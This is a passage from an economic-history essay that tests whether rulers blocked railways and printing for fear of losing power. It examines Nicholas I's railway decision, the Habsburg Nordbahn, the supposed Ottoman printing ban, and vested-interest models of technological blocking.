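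Gerstner was left with an experimental short line from St Petersburg to the imperial residence at Tsarskoye Selo and on to Pavlovsk, and he formed a company with a capital of 3 million roubles to build it. The line opened in October 1837, and he added a concert hall at Pavlovsk to attract passengers.

### The order of 1842

The experiment did not settle the dispute. Levin regards the line as proof that Russian railways could run in winter and make money, but Kolpakov found that its high cost gave opponents new arguments. Several people offered to build a line from St Petersburg to Moscow, and the government turned them all down. In 1838 one of them, the Moscow landowner and businessman A. V. Abaza, proposed two tracks, one for steam trains carrying passengers and mail and the other for horse-drawn goods wagons, so that carters would keep their living. He promised investors 10%. A committee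 that included Kankrin and Toll thought his figures were guesswork. The committee's other concern was political, though far from a fear of revolution. Its members feared that a collapse would ruin many of the tsar's subjects and embarrass a government that had encouraged them to invest.

Nicholas meanwhile sent two engineers, Pavel Melnikov and Nikolai Kraft, to study American railways for a year. They came back in 1840 convinced that Russia could build its own. When bankers in Leipzig offered to finance the Moscow line if the state guaranteed shareholders 4%, Nicholas had a special committee examine the project. Benckendorff chaired it, and both engineers were members. The transport department and most of the ministers rejected the committee's conclusions. On 13 January 1842 (by the Russian calendar, then 12 days behind the western one), the tsar heard both sides, declared that the railway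 would benefit industry and trade, and ordered the treasury to build it and the state to keep it. The formal decree followed on 1 February. Levin writes that Nicholas had his son, the future Alexander II, supervise the project because the ministers opposed it.

The largest railway decision of the reign was nearly the opposite of what the quotation from Kankrin implies. Nicholas overruled his ministers in favour of the railway, eleven years before the Crimean War began. The American historian Richard Mowbray Haywood, who spent years in the Russian archives, made this point central to his 1998 history of the line. His son Charles Haywood summarises the book in a review for The Worthy House, *Russia Enters the Railway Age, 1842–1855* (2025). The elder Haywood held that the government, with the tsar "in the forefront", led the effort to modernise while the nobility and the merchants hung back.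 A son's review is not impartial evidence of the book's quality, but Kolpakov, Levin and Shashkova all agree that Nicholas decided the matter over his ministers' opposition.

### Did fear hold Russia back?

Acemoglu and Robinson could reply that officials cited cost and snow to conceal their real fears, since ministers do not usually tell a tsar that his rule is insecure.

Yet these ministers did raise public order when it worried them, as Kankrin did over the carters. *The "Ruler Legend"* (Haywood, 1978), a study of how the government chose the route, records that after the tsar had given his order, the interior minister, Lev Perovsky, argued for a line through the old city of Novgorod. This was partly because he expected large numbers of passengers and wanted a headquarters there for the police who would watch them. Nicholas preferred the direct line. If Perovsky could say openly that travellers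 needed watching, he and his colleagues could have said that railways would bring revolution, but accounts of the debate do not give that argument prominence. As head of the political police, Benckendorff had more reason than anyone to worry about conspirators on trains, yet he chaired the committee whose favourable report the other ministers rejected.

A railway could also make an autocrat safer. Gerstner had told Nicholas that his commands would reach Kazan or Odessa in three days. Haywood notes that once the Moscow line was running, a military unit could travel between the two capitals in 48 to 62 hours, compared with more than four weeks marching by road. In a country with a large standing army, a state-owned railway probably strengthened the ruler, and Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out technologies that do this.

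The economic doubts look better founded in hindsight than the technical ones. The *Baltische Wochenschrift*, a farming and trade journal, put the capital spent on the line at 74.5 million roubles in 1865, including 7.2 million for rolling stock. Haywood's figure is higher, at about 90 million. Either sum was enormous for a poor agrarian country. Money ran short from 1846, after bad harvests and epidemics, and the army's expenses grew with the European revolutions of 1848. The line opened in late 1851, three years behind schedule, and for many years its revenue barely covered running costs and interest. Kankrin was wrong to think that railways could not work in Russia, but he had some reason to doubt that this one would pay soon.

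Political fear therefore explains rather little of the seven-year delay between Gerstner's proposal and the tsar's order. Gerstner's demand for a monopoly, the state's debts and a transport department devoted to canals explain more. Fear may have played a larger part in deciding who could own a railway, since Nicholas wanted the government to own the main line permanently. But his officials also had practical reasons to prefer state ownership, because private builders might go bankrupt halfway and foreign ones might end up controlling the country's transport. The railway debate does not settle whether the government obstructed factories or whether it kept serfdom for political reasons, which are separate parts of Acemoglu and Robinson's case. Haywood thought that Nicholas wanted a richer and stronger Russia without great social change.

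### How much track Nicholas built

Under Nicholas, Russia built the Tsarskoye Selo line and the line to Moscow, so the claim that it built only one is wrong. A third line, in Russian-ruled Poland, ran from Warsaw to the Austrian border, where it joined the route to Vienna. Nicholas's government approved it in 1839 as a private venture, and the treasury had to finish it when the company could not.

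Kolpakov gives the total at the end of the reign as 980 versts (1,045 km), about 1.5% of the world's railways. A figure of about 920 km for 1855 also circulates, probably because versts were mistaken for kilometres. The Tsarskoye Selo line (27 km), the Moscow line (644 km) and the Polish line (a little over 300 km) together came to about 980 km, or 920 versts. Kolpakov's larger total could include branches and the first stretch of a new line from St Petersburg towards Warsaw, which had reached Gatchina by 1853.

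Three lines are still very few for so large a country, and construction sped up greatly after the Crimean War. Acemoglu and Robinson are right that Russia had little track in 1855, but wrong to attribute the shortage to a ban.

### Francis I and the Nordbahn

The Habsburg government under Francis I authorised the first long railway on the European mainland. In 1824 it gave Gerstner a 50-year charter for a horse-drawn line between Budweis in Bohemia and Linz on the Danube, mainly to carry salt. This was ten years before he went to Russia. The company completed the 129 km line in 1832. Acemoglu and Robinson's statement that the first Habsburg railway had to wait until Francis died is true only of steam railways.

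Francis specifically refused steam railways, if Blum's report is correct. Around 1830 Franz Xaver Riepl, a professor in Vienna, planned a steam railway from the capital north through Moravia to the coal and salt districts of Silesia and Galicia. He persuaded Salomon Rothschild, head of the Vienna branch of the banking family, to support it, but the plan did not go ahead while Francis lived. Francis died in March 1835, and within two months Rothschild petitioned the new emperor, Ferdinand I. In March 1836 Ferdinand granted a 50-year charter for a main line from Vienna to Bochnia, east of Kraków, with several branches. Rothschild raised the capital privately and named the company the Kaiser Ferdinands-Nordbahn, or Emperor Ferdinand's Northern Railway. Its first regular trains ran in January 1838, and the line reached Brünn (now Brno), the Moravian capital, in 1839.

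This sequence is the best evidence for blocking in the two empires. The plan, the banker and the route were much the same before and after March 1835, and only the emperor changed. Francis may have feared revolution, but an old man's dislike of novelty would have had the same effect. If he did fear it, he could keep most of the benefit of railways by allowing only slow ones, which could carry salt but could not move a crowd quickly.

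Francis's refusal did little harm, however. The commercial value of steam railways had become clear only in 1830, when the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, and the first German steam line, a few kilometres between Nuremberg and Fürth, did not open until December 1835. Francis delayed the Nordbahn by five years at most, and it was still among the first long steam railways on the Continent.

The second half of Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, that the government under Chancellor Metternich "kept to the same policies" after 1835, does not fit what happened. Metternich supported Rothschild's petition. In December 1841 his government decided that the state would build the main lines where private companies did not, and by 1845 state trains ran from Olmütz, on the Nordbahn, to Prague. Metternich's police censored newspapers and hunted liberals throughout these years, so his regime certainly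 feared revolution, but it did not refuse railways. In 1849 a Russian corps travelled by rail from Poland into Moravia to help the Austrian army crush the revolution in Hungary.

### Comparing the networks

The Habsburg lands had far less track than the German states but far more than Russia. The table gives the approximate length of steam railways in each. Estimates vary between sources, especially for the early years, and the Habsburg figures exclude the empire's Italian provinces.

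| | Track in 1840 (km) | Track in 1850 (km) | Track in 1860 (km) | Km per million people, 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German states, including Prussia | 470 | 5,900 | 11,100 | 165 |
| France | 400–500 | 2,900 | 9,200 | 80 |
| Habsburg Empire | 140 | 1,600 | 4,500 | 50 |
| Russia | 27 | 500 | 1,600 | 7 |
| Spain | none | 28 | 1,600–1,900 | 2 |

The pace of Habsburg railway building does not suggest that political fear was the main cause of the empire's lag. If it were, the network should have grown slowly under Metternich and caught up after he fell in 1848. But in the 1840s it grew about as fast as the German network, though from a lower base. The ratio of German to Habsburg track was between three and four to one in both 1840 and 1850. The Habsburg network nearly trebled in the 1850s, but France, which had no comparable ban to lift, trebled its own in the same decade.

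Prussia is also an awkward comparison for the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the historian Clive Trebilcock, who found the Prussian authorities "notably suspicious of the railways at the outset". Such suspicion was evidently common among officials in the 1830s, so it does not alone distinguish the countries that built railways quickly from those that did not.

Spain had less track per head than Russia in 1850, even though its rulers did not fear railways. It had emerged from a civil war in 1840 with an indebted state and little private capital, and mountains separated its main cities. Similar obstacles explain a good part of the Habsburg Empire's lag in railway building. The natural route from Vienna to the port of Trieste crosses the Alps, and engineers only completed the difficult section over the Semmering pass in 1854. Much of Hungary was thinly populated farmland that produced little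 freight except grain, which could go by river.

Fear of revolution might have delayed one important Habsburg line by up to five years, but it poorly explains the gap that remained in 1850. Russia opened its first steam railway in the same year as the Nordbahn's first trial runs, and its much larger gap is more likely due to long distances and the state of the treasury.

### The Papal States

The Papal States, the territory in central Italy that the pope ruled as a king, are a clearer example of a ban. Gregory XVI, pope from 1831 to 1846, did not allow railways there. His successor, Pius IX, set up a commission to plan them within months of his election and approved several lines before the end of 1846. As in Vienna, the policy changed when the ruler did, but here the refusal lasted 15 years, even as neighbouring Tuscany and Naples began running trains.

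Gregory's reasons for blocking railways are less certain than the fact that he blocked them. He certainly feared revolution, since rebels had seized much of his territory in the first weeks of his reign and he had needed Austrian troops to recover it. But the best-known evidence of his view of railways is a pun attributed to him, which turns the French *chemin de fer* (railway) into *chemin d'enfer* (road to hell), and it is no more reliable than Francis's remark. Even after railways were permitted, the revolution of 1848–49 and a shortage of money delayed construction. The first line, a short one from Rome to Frascati, opened only in 1856, ten years after Gregory's death.

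## Printing in the Ottoman Empire and the ruler's legitimacy

Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1480 western Europe had more than 110 presses. The first authorised press for Turkish, in the Ottoman capital Istanbul, published its first book in 1729, though the sultans could have afforded a press at any time. Many histories attribute the delay to a ban. They report that in 1485 Sultan Bayezid II outlawed printing in Arabic script, which Turkish used until 1928, and that his son Selim I renewed the order in 1515 on pain of death. Economists have used this story to build a theory of why rulers block technology, but historians have found very little evidence for the ban.

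### A ruler who fears for his revenue

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) describes a ruler who is in no immediate danger of being removed but refuses a productive technology because he fears that his subjects will pay less tax. The political replacement effect, by contrast, depends on a ruler's fear of losing office.

Suppose the law sets a tax of 20% of output, but a quarter of the revenue is lost to evasion, corruption and the cost of collection. The ruler receives 15%, which is his effective tax rate. That rate depends partly on his legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance of his right to rule, because people who accept it are less inclined to hide their harvest. Soldiers supply legitimacy through force, and preachers and scholars supply it through loyalty. A new technology can make either group more or less able to do so.

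Let θ be the most productive use of the technology that the ruler allows. If θ = 1, he allows none and the country keeps its old methods. The largest possible value, θ*, is the use that would produce the most if he left everybody free. Output is S₀θ and his effective tax rate is β₀e^(gθ), where g measures what the technology does to his legitimacy. A positive g means that wider use strengthens it, and a negative g means that wider use weakens it. (Coşgel and colleagues write γ for this, but Acemoglu and Robinson use that letter for something else.) The ruler's revenue is his tax rate times output:

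β₀S₀θe^(gθ).

If the ruler loosens the rules slightly, output grows at the proportional rate 1/θ and his share of it changes at the proportional rate g. His revenue therefore rises as long as 1/θ + g is positive, and if g is negative, it peaks at θ = −1/g. If g is −1/θ* or higher, revenue rises all the way to θ*, so he allows free use. If g is between −1 and −1/θ*, revenue peaks before θ*, so he permits uses up to the peak and forbids the rest. If g is −1 or lower, revenue falls from the first use, so he bans the technology.

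The table gives the revenue, in units of β₀S₀, of three rulers who differ only in g, for a case where free use would double output (θ* = 2). Under the formula, a ruler with a lower g starts with less revenue, so the figures are useful for comparing one ruler's choices but not for comparing rulers.

| g | Revenue under a ban (θ = 1) | Revenue with a cap at θ = 1.25 | Revenue under free use (θ = 2) | Decision |
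|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.741 | 0.859 | 1.098 | allows free use |
| −0.8 | 0.449 | 0.460 | 0.404 | caps use at 1.25 |
| −1.2 | 0.301 | 0.279 | 0.181 | bans |

For the ruler with g = −0.8, free use would double output but cut his share of it to 45% of his share under a ban, so he would lose a tenth of his revenue. The cap earns him about 2% more than a ban, and the country gets a quarter of the possible gain.

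The ruler's advantage from the cap is so small that the cost of policing can decide whether he prefers it to a ban. If checking every book cost him 0.02 and keeping presses out cost nothing, the cap would leave him 0.440 and he would prefer the ban. Coşgel and colleagues use this to explain why the sultans did not license presses and censor them, as many European rulers did. An official can enforce a rule against a script more cheaply than a rule against particular books. In western Europe a printer could also move to the next state, which made any ban expensive to enforce. European rulers also had less to protect, because they had relied less on the Church for their authority since the thirteenth century, when universities ended its control of book production.

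In this model, unlike Acemoglu and Robinson's, a ruler can restrict a technology as well as ban or admit it. Oddly, whether the ruler bans it depends only on g, not on θ*, so a ruler with g = −1.2 would refuse a technology that could multiply output by ten. The model also ranks all uses on a single scale, so the most productive use always affects legitimacy the most. But a printed arithmetic book might help trade more than a printed sermon and harm preachers less, and a ruler who could tell them apart would allow the book and forbid the sermon.

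### Scholars and guns

Coşgel and colleagues argue that printing in Arabic letters had a strongly negative g because the sultans owed so much of their legitimacy to religious scholars, the ulema, who taught, judged lawsuits and gave opinions on Islamic law. The Ottomans brought the ulema into the government more fully than earlier Muslim rulers had, paying them and appointing their head, the şeyhülislam or chief jurisconsult. In return, preachers gave the Friday sermon in the sultan's name. Scholars could also help directly with taxes. Ebussuud, a sixteenth-century şeyhülislam, held that the tithe could lawfully be as much as half of the crop rather than a tenth.

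The scholars' authority rested on personal teaching. A student read a text aloud to his teacher until the teacher was satisfied that he understood it, and only then could he pass it on to others. Printed books would have let people learn without a scholar, which would have made scholars less useful to the sultan. Coşgel and colleagues add that the sultans could see what print did to the Catholic Church in the Reformation, when Protestants used pictures and public readings to reach even people who could not read. But Luther's protest came in 1517, two years after the second of the supposed decrees, so the Reformation might explain why a ban lasted but not why it began.

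The same dynasty adopted firearms quickly. The Ottomans encountered them in the 1380s, and within a few decades the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, were using them. By the middle of the sixteenth century most Janissaries carried guns. In the model, guns have a positive g because they won taxable land and made soldiers, who did much of the tax collecting, more frightening to taxpayers. In 1603–04 almost two-thirds of the tax farmers, who bought the right to collect a tax for the state, came from the military. But the provincial cavalry got guns later, partly because early guns suited horsemen badly and partly because the government wanted to control the spread of weapons in the countryside.

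The Ottomans' use of firearms is good evidence against the old claim that they distrusted everything new. It is weaker evidence for the legitimacy theory, because guns and books also differed in who paid for them. The sultan bought guns for his own army, whereas a printer had to find private customers.

The sultans allowed some non-Muslims to run presses. According to Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*, two Jewish brothers from Spain, David and Samuel ben Nahmias, printed a book of Jewish law in the city in December 1493. An Armenian press followed in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627, although the Jesuits had the Greek press closed a year later. These presses fit the model well enough. Books in Hebrew, Armenian or Greek letters did not compete with Muslim scholars, so the sultan lost no legitimacy by allowing them.

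### The press of 1727

In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III gave İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania, and his partner Said Efendi permission to print in Turkish. Müteferrika had sent him an essay arguing that printing would make books cheaper and more accurate. The şeyhülislam issued a fatwa, or legal opinion, in favour. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) points out that the fatwa excluded books on Islamic law, theology, Quranic commentary and the sayings of the Prophet, and named three judges to check the printed books for mistakes. Between 1729 and 1742 the press printed 12,500 copies of seventeen works.

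Coşgel and colleagues attribute the change of policy to a change in who gave the sultan legitimacy. In the seventeenth century a few families came to dominate the top religious posts, and local scholars came to resent their leaders. Half of the 58 men who served as şeyhülislam between 1708 and 1839 came from eleven families. Meanwhile the ayan, local notables with land or family standing, became the recognised representatives of their districts. The sultans increasingly gave them the right to collect taxes, eventually for life. Their influence came from protecting and representing local people, so printed books did not threaten it.

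*Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2011) presents a second model, in which two groups supply the ruler's legitimacy. A technology's overall effect is the sum of its effects on each group, weighted by that group's importance. Suppose printing has an effect of −1.5 on the scholars and none on the notables. If the scholars' importance is 0.8, the overall effect is −1.2. If their importance drops to 0.3, the overall effect is only −0.45. The ruler accepts the technology once the total rises above a threshold, which is below zero because printing also raises output. As the scholars become less important, the sultan has less to lose from printing, so he may accept it even if the notables do not campaign for it.

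This explanation is coherent, but the evidence for it is indirect. A religious hierarchy controlled by a few families may be unpopular and still legitimize the sultan's rule just as effectively at Friday prayers. Ahmed III evidently still valued the scholars' approval, since he obtained a fatwa before he let the press open.

### Is there any evidence of a ban?

Coşgel and colleagues recognize that the decree of 1485 is doubtful. Mystakidis mentioned it in a Turkish historical journal in 1911, but five years later Efdaleddin Tekiner replied in the same journal that the Ottoman archives contain no edicts from before 1553, so Mystakidis could not have seen it. Coşgel and colleagues rely instead on two indirect signs of a restriction. The permission given to Müteferrika describes printing as a bride whom the sultan is unveiling and will not hide again, which sounds like the end of a prohibition.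 And before the eighteenth century, the only printed books in Arabic letters in the empire were imports. In their 2011 paper they conclude that, with or without the decree, the absence of printed books indicates a ban. But that absence is what they are trying to explain, and it would also be expected if nobody had wanted to print.

The historian Kathryn Schwartz looked for a decree banning print in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017). Blair (2023), Schwartz's former teacher, goes through the argument step by step in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*. Historians had mentioned four bans, but Schwartz found evidence of only two decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. One is the permission of 1727. In the other, from 1588, Murad III ordered that nobody should stop European booksellers from selling Arabic books in the empire. People had probably been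 troubling the booksellers, but the order shows that the sultan himself did not object to print in Arabic letters.

Schwartz then traced the earliest claim of a ban through footnotes to a 1584 book by the French traveller André Thevet. He gave no source and knew no Arabic, and the man who had actually written his account of a voyage to Brazil sued him when he published it. *Ottoman Governance and Development*, a post on the political economy blog Broadstreet, includes Thevet's passage in English. He dates Bayezid's decree to 1483, two years earlier than most later writers do, and says it forbade the Turks "on the pain of death to not consume printed books". A ban on using printed books is hard to reconcile with the order of 1588. In the same passage, Thevet claims that the Armenians produced books only by hand, although an Armenian press had operated in Istanbul less than twenty years before.

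Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among the Janissaries as a prisoner of war and spoke their language, contradicted Thevet. He wrote that the Turks did not print, but not "because they are prohibited to print". He noted that people commonly believed in a ban, so the story was already well established by the late seventeenth century. A century later, an official of the French royal library cited an ordinance of 1515, relying on manuscript notes that nobody has since identified. Schwartz suspected that this claim also came from Thevet.

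She thought the story had lasted because European writers could use it to portray the Ottomans as backward, and nineteenth-century Ottoman historians could use it to argue for limiting the power of religion. Schwartz (2017), in *Book history, print, and the Middle East*, criticizes historians more broadly for taking early modern Europe as the standard, and so treating the four centuries before printing became common in the Middle East as a failure that needed explaining.

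Her evidence cannot prove that no sultan ever forbade printing. If the archives hold no edicts from before 1553, a decree of 1485 could have disappeared. But anyone who believes in it has to rely on a careless writer working a century later. Istanbul Tarihi calls the ban unfounded but records several stories of officials stopping particular presses. In two of them, the authorities threw imported equipment into the sea, and in another they executed a convert who wanted to bring a press to the city. It adds that nobody can verify these accounts. A document confirming even one of them would be better evidence of blocking than the reported decrees of 1485 and 1515.

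### Printing before Müteferrika

Printing in Arabic letters in the empire began before Müteferrika. Athanasios Dabbās, a Christian clergyman, printed religious books in Arabic in Aleppo from 1706 to 1711. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025), an article in the journal OTAM, describes receipts from the 1690s for the poll tax on non-Muslims, printed in Arabic letters from carved blocks. The government, which had reformed this tax in 1691, may have ordered the receipts, or forgers may have made them to cheat it. No Muslim or state press existed at the time, so a Jewish or Armenian press in Istanbul may have printed them.

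If the receipts were official, the state was printing in Arabic letters to collect taxes a generation before it supposedly lifted its ban. If they were forgeries, somebody in the city had the skill and a motive to print Arabic letters but left no books that we know of. In either case the technique was available. According to the article, both Müteferrika and Joseph von Petrasch, an eighteenth-century European writer, mentioned Ottoman discussions about introducing printing in the second half of the seventeenth century. The idea had therefore probably reached the government by then, but no record has been found of why it did not go ahead.

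### Other reasons not to print

The simplest alternative explanation is that few people would have bought the books. Historians usually put Ottoman literacy at 2–3% as late as 1800, compared with 10–30% in sixteenth-century western Europe. Müteferrika's successors printed only one book, a second edition of his dictionary, before the press closed because of poor sales. When an official named Raşid Efendi revived it in the 1780s, he lost money on his first three books and would print more only if the state paid. Istanbul Tarihi points out that Hebrew, Greek and Armenian printers could also sell to readers abroad, whereas Turkish books had almost no market outside the empire.

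Coşgel and colleagues reply that Müteferrika was not allowed to print religious books, which would have sold, as Bibles did in Europe when few people could read. This is a fair objection to using his sales as evidence of low demand. But their own figures suggest that the ban on religious books was not the main obstacle. The state lifted it in 1802. In the decade after 1831, six new presses printed 278 books, only 22% of them on religious subjects. In the following decade, thirteen more presses printed 394 books, 31% of them religious. The other books included schoolbooks and official publications, for which the state had created the demand.

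Arabic type was also expensive and unattractive. Arabic letters join up and change shape according to their position in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type than for Latin or Hebrew. Müteferrika's partners had to send six craftsmen to the Netherlands, where the type they needed, about 200 to 250 kg of it, was cast. Readers who were used to fine calligraphy disliked the look of European printing in Arabic. These problems may help explain why Ottoman printing grew fast after the arrival of lithography, which reproduces a handwritten page without type.

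A third explanation is that scribes were protecting their income. Istanbul Tarihi estimates that there were 80,000 scribes in the empire in the eighteenth century, 6,000 of them in Istanbul, and suggests that the limit on printing religious books was a concession to them. If so, the opposition came from people who stood to lose income, and the sultan's legitimacy had little to do with it. The limit fits both this explanation and the one based on legitimacy, because religious texts were the scholars' domain and also a large part of the scribes' work.

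According to the historian Nil Pektaş, Ottoman officials also had little use for a press because their special handwritten scripts showed a document's status and proved that it was genuine (cited in Popescu and Popa 2022, *Imperial Rule and Long-Run Development*). If the printed tax receipts were forgeries, officials had reason to worry that presses could be used to fake government documents.

Başaran questions whether scholars and calligraphers opposed printing at all, since she finds that they ran much of it. Two senior judges took over Müteferrika's press after his death. The first director of the state press, appointed in 1797, was a religious professor who headed the military engineering school. Calligraphers designed the look of the printed page. In her account, scholars quarrelled with the press mainly because they wanted a larger part in it. However, her evidence comes from the eighteenth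 and nineteenth centuries, when, according to Coşgel and colleagues, scholars had already lost influence. It therefore doesn't show how their predecessors would have advised Bayezid II.

### What remains of the legitimacy model

Without the decrees, there is no direct support for the model's most dramatic application, in which a ruler with g below −1 enforces a complete ban for more than two centuries. Nobody may have asked to print, in which case the sultans never had to refuse and there was no decision for the model to explain.

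A weaker version is possible, in which people who might have opened a press never asked because they expected a refusal or worse. A ruler can deter a technology this way without leaving any document, and Müteferrika's care in collecting approvals would make sense if he thought printing without them was dangerous. But it is hard to tell this kind of deterrence from lack of interest. Evidence such as rejected petitions, confiscated type, or letters from a would-be printer who was afraid to proceed would distinguish the two.

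The model is a better fit for the terms the sultan set for printing in 1727. He allowed dictionaries, histories and geography books but left religious books to the copyists and their scholarly readers. The ruler with g = −0.8 likewise limits the technology to its less threatening uses. Religious books were probably also the most profitable, so the assumption that the most productive use is the most dangerous is more plausible here than in general. But a sultan who only wanted to placate the scribes, or who respected the scholars' opinion on religious matters, would have chosen the same terms.

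The scholars' support for the press is a problem for the model, which treats them as the group that loses from printing. Coşgel and colleagues could reply that by 1727 the scholars were too weak to resist, or that they consented in exchange for the exclusion of religious books. These replies conflict, because the scholars would have needed some power to win that concession. The model is therefore more convincing as an account of how a ruler might restrict printing than as an explanation of why Turkish printing began so late.

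### What printing did for European cities

If the sultans did keep printing out, the harm to the economy depends on how much presses would have helped it. Dittmar (2011) measured this for Europe in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, comparing the later growth of 205 cities that had a press by 1500 with that of other cities. He used population because incomes for individual cities are mostly unknown. After he controlled for factors such as size, harbours, rivers, universities and political institutions, the early printing cities grew about 21% more between 1500 and 1600. They had grown no faster than the others in the century before, so printers had probably not just chosen cities that were already growing faster.

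Dittmar also used each city's distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of printing on growth. At first only a few men in Mainz knew how to make type, and they carried the secret outwards, so closer cities tended to get a press sooner, whatever their prospects. Distance from Mainz had no bearing on growth before printing. The estimated effect was again very large. Most of the gain went to ports, where merchants could profit from printed textbooks on commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping. In other cities the advantage was modest and could have been chance.

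These results make it likely that printing was beneficial, though they do not show how much a whole country gained. Cities grew by attracting migrants, so some of the printing cities' growth may have come at the expense of other places, and economists have found no evidence that printing raised the productivity of entire countries. The figures are even harder to apply to the Ottoman Empire. Istanbul, Salonica and Izmir were ports with Hebrew presses, and Greek and Armenian merchants could get books in their own languages. The lack of Turkish printing mainly hurt Muslim readers, and nobody has estimated their loss.

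### Literacy on either side of the frontier

Popescu and Popa compared how long each of 465 small regions in 14 countries had belonged to the Ottoman Empire with its income per person in 2016. Within the same country, 300 more years of Ottoman rule went with an income of about €8,100 instead of €10,300. They attribute much of the difference to poor education and regard the late spread of printing as an important reason for it.

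The second test uses Romania, where Transylvania, in the north-west, belonged to the Habsburgs from 1711 to 1918, while Wallachia and Moldavia, in the south and east, were dependencies of the sultan until the nineteenth century. Comparing districts near the old border makes it less likely that climate or trade explains a gap. In 1930 literacy was between 9 and 21 percentage points lower on the Ottoman side, depending on the method. The low figure comes from matching districts with similar climates and ethnic mixes, which matters because more Hungarians and Germans lived on the Habsburg side. In simple averages, literacy was 17% on the Habsburg side and 11.5% on the Ottoman side in 1880, 34% on both sides in 1910, and 67% and 51% in 1930.

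In *When do imperial legacies fade?*, Popescu and Nikolić find a much larger gap in Yugoslavia. They compare the two sides of the 1739 Habsburg–Ottoman frontier and find that literacy in 1931 was about 41 percentage points lower on the formerly Ottoman side. The gap narrowed greatly after the Second World War, when the government built schools everywhere, but a gap remained in Muslim districts even though the schools were comparable. They attribute this to families' resistance to schooling rather than a shortage of schools.

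These comparisons can show the effect of living on one side of a border, but they cannot isolate the effect of printing, because the Habsburg and Ottoman sides had different taxes, landlords, courts and schools as well as different numbers of presses. By 1931, Serbia and Bosnia had also been out of Ottoman control for more than fifty years. Popescu has since questioned the border itself, writing in *Imperial Borderlands* that neither empire governed its territory uniformly and that the divide between developed and underdeveloped areas does not begin at the border.

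The supposed ban on printing is an especially poor explanation for the Romanian gap. It applied to Arabic letters, and the people on both sides were mostly Christians who did not use them. Wallachia and Moldavia were even centres of Greek publishing in the eighteenth century. Popescu and Popa's own figures also give this explanation little support. In their main estimate, a region that had always been Ottoman would be about 38% poorer today than one that never had been. Accounting for where printshops stood in 1700 reduces the difference only to about 35%. They rightly reply that printshops are a crude measure, since most regions had none, but that leaves the role of the press unmeasured.

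A better test of the press's effect on literacy would compare people who lived under the same sultan but could get different books, such as Muslims and their Jewish, Greek or Armenian neighbours in one town. These communities also had different schools and trades, so researchers would have to track each one's literacy before and after it acquired a press. For Muslims, the later period would be the decades after 1831, when Turkish printing became common.

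## Guilds, established firms and landowners who stand to lose income

The Ottoman sultan may have kept religious books out of print in 1727 to protect the scribes' income rather than his own power. Much of the economic literature explains blocking in this way. In these accounts, people who earn their living from old methods oppose new technology, and they can pay, persuade or frighten rulers into blocking it.

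### Why a small group can beat a whole country

The economist Mancur Olson set out the reasoning in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). A better loom might save every household a few pence a year, which is too little for anyone to campaign for. The weavers whose trade it would ruin have far more at stake and are few enough to organise. They also have little reason to care what their privileges cost everyone else. If they receive 1% of the national income, they bear about 1% of any loss they inflict on the country, so a ban that earns them £1 million benefits them unless it costs the country more than £100 million. Olson concluded that stable countries accumulate such groups and grow more slowly as a result. He attributed the fast growth of West Germany and Japan after 1945 partly to dictatorship and occupation, which had broken up such groups there.

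In his 1990 history of technology, Mokyr observed that societies seldom stay inventive for long, because successful innovators acquire interests to defend. Europe as a whole stayed inventive because it consisted of rival states, so an inventor who met resistance in one could try another.

Krusell and Ríos-Rull (1996), in *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth*, built a mathematical model in which people vote on policy. Those who profit from the current technology have enough influence to get newer technologies banned, and innovation resumes only as they leave the economy. The country goes through long cycles of growth and stagnation, even though the model has no ruler who fears losing power. Their preliminary paper, *Choosing Not To Grow* (1992), assumed that people could not trade votes, so those who gained from growth could not buy the consent of those who lost.

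In *Monopoly Rights* (1997), Prescott and Parente modelled an economy in which a coalition of workers or other suppliers in each industry has the sole right to sell its services to firms that use a particular production process. They found that ending these rights could roughly triple output with no extra labour or capital, because firms were using inferior technology and using it badly. Earlier studies had estimated the loss from monopoly at a few percent of output. In *Barriers to Riches* (2000), they argued that poor countries would soon be rich if they stopped protecting industry insiders.

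Cotton mills between the world wars are an example of this kind of resistance. Mill workers in the Bombay region were mostly men who spent their working lives in the industry, and they had strong unions. They went on strike about 1,000 times, usually against changes that would have raised output per worker and cut jobs. Japanese mill workers had less to lose, because they were mostly young women who stayed a few years and had no unions.

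The threefold figure comes from a model, and losses measured in real cases look smaller. Acemoglu and Robinson describe Telmex, which kept its monopoly on Mexico's landlines when the government privatised it in 1990. The OECD estimated that the resulting distortions cost Mexico 1.8% of GDP a year between 2005 and 2009, not counting what the company spent defending its position. That is a large loss from one industry, but a country would need many such monopolies to lose two-thirds of its output.

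Many industries could block new technology if governments sold protection one industry at a time. *For Sale* (Bridgman, Livshits and MacGee, 2004) models a government that cares about both national income and bribes. Skilled workers in each industry offer it a bribe to ban the next technology, and they can expel any member who will not pay. Young workers who would benefit from the technology cannot exclude non-payers from its benefits, so each leaves the others to pay and they raise nothing.

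In this model, an industry can buy protection for less when technical progress is slower. Suppose the government values one coin in bribes as highly as three coins of national income. The industry must then pay a bribe of 1 coin to ban a technology worth 3 coins to the country, and 10 coins to ban one worth 30. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an insecure ruler is also most likely to block small advances, so a country that rejects small advances and accepts large ones could fit either model.

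Bridgman and colleagues add that a ban on a technology must come with a ban on imports, or foreign firms that use the technology will undercut the protected industry. The Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs* describes the reverse effect, in which high tariffs encouraged American firms to collude and workers to form industry-wide unions. Most of the damage came from the resulting monopolies. Schmitz (2025), in *Economists Should Be Studying Monopoly Much More Extensively*, argues that economists from Adam Smith to the 1930s understood that many kinds of group could monopolise a market, but that the profession lost interest after it adopted a mistaken view of monopoly.

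### How a firm buys a delay

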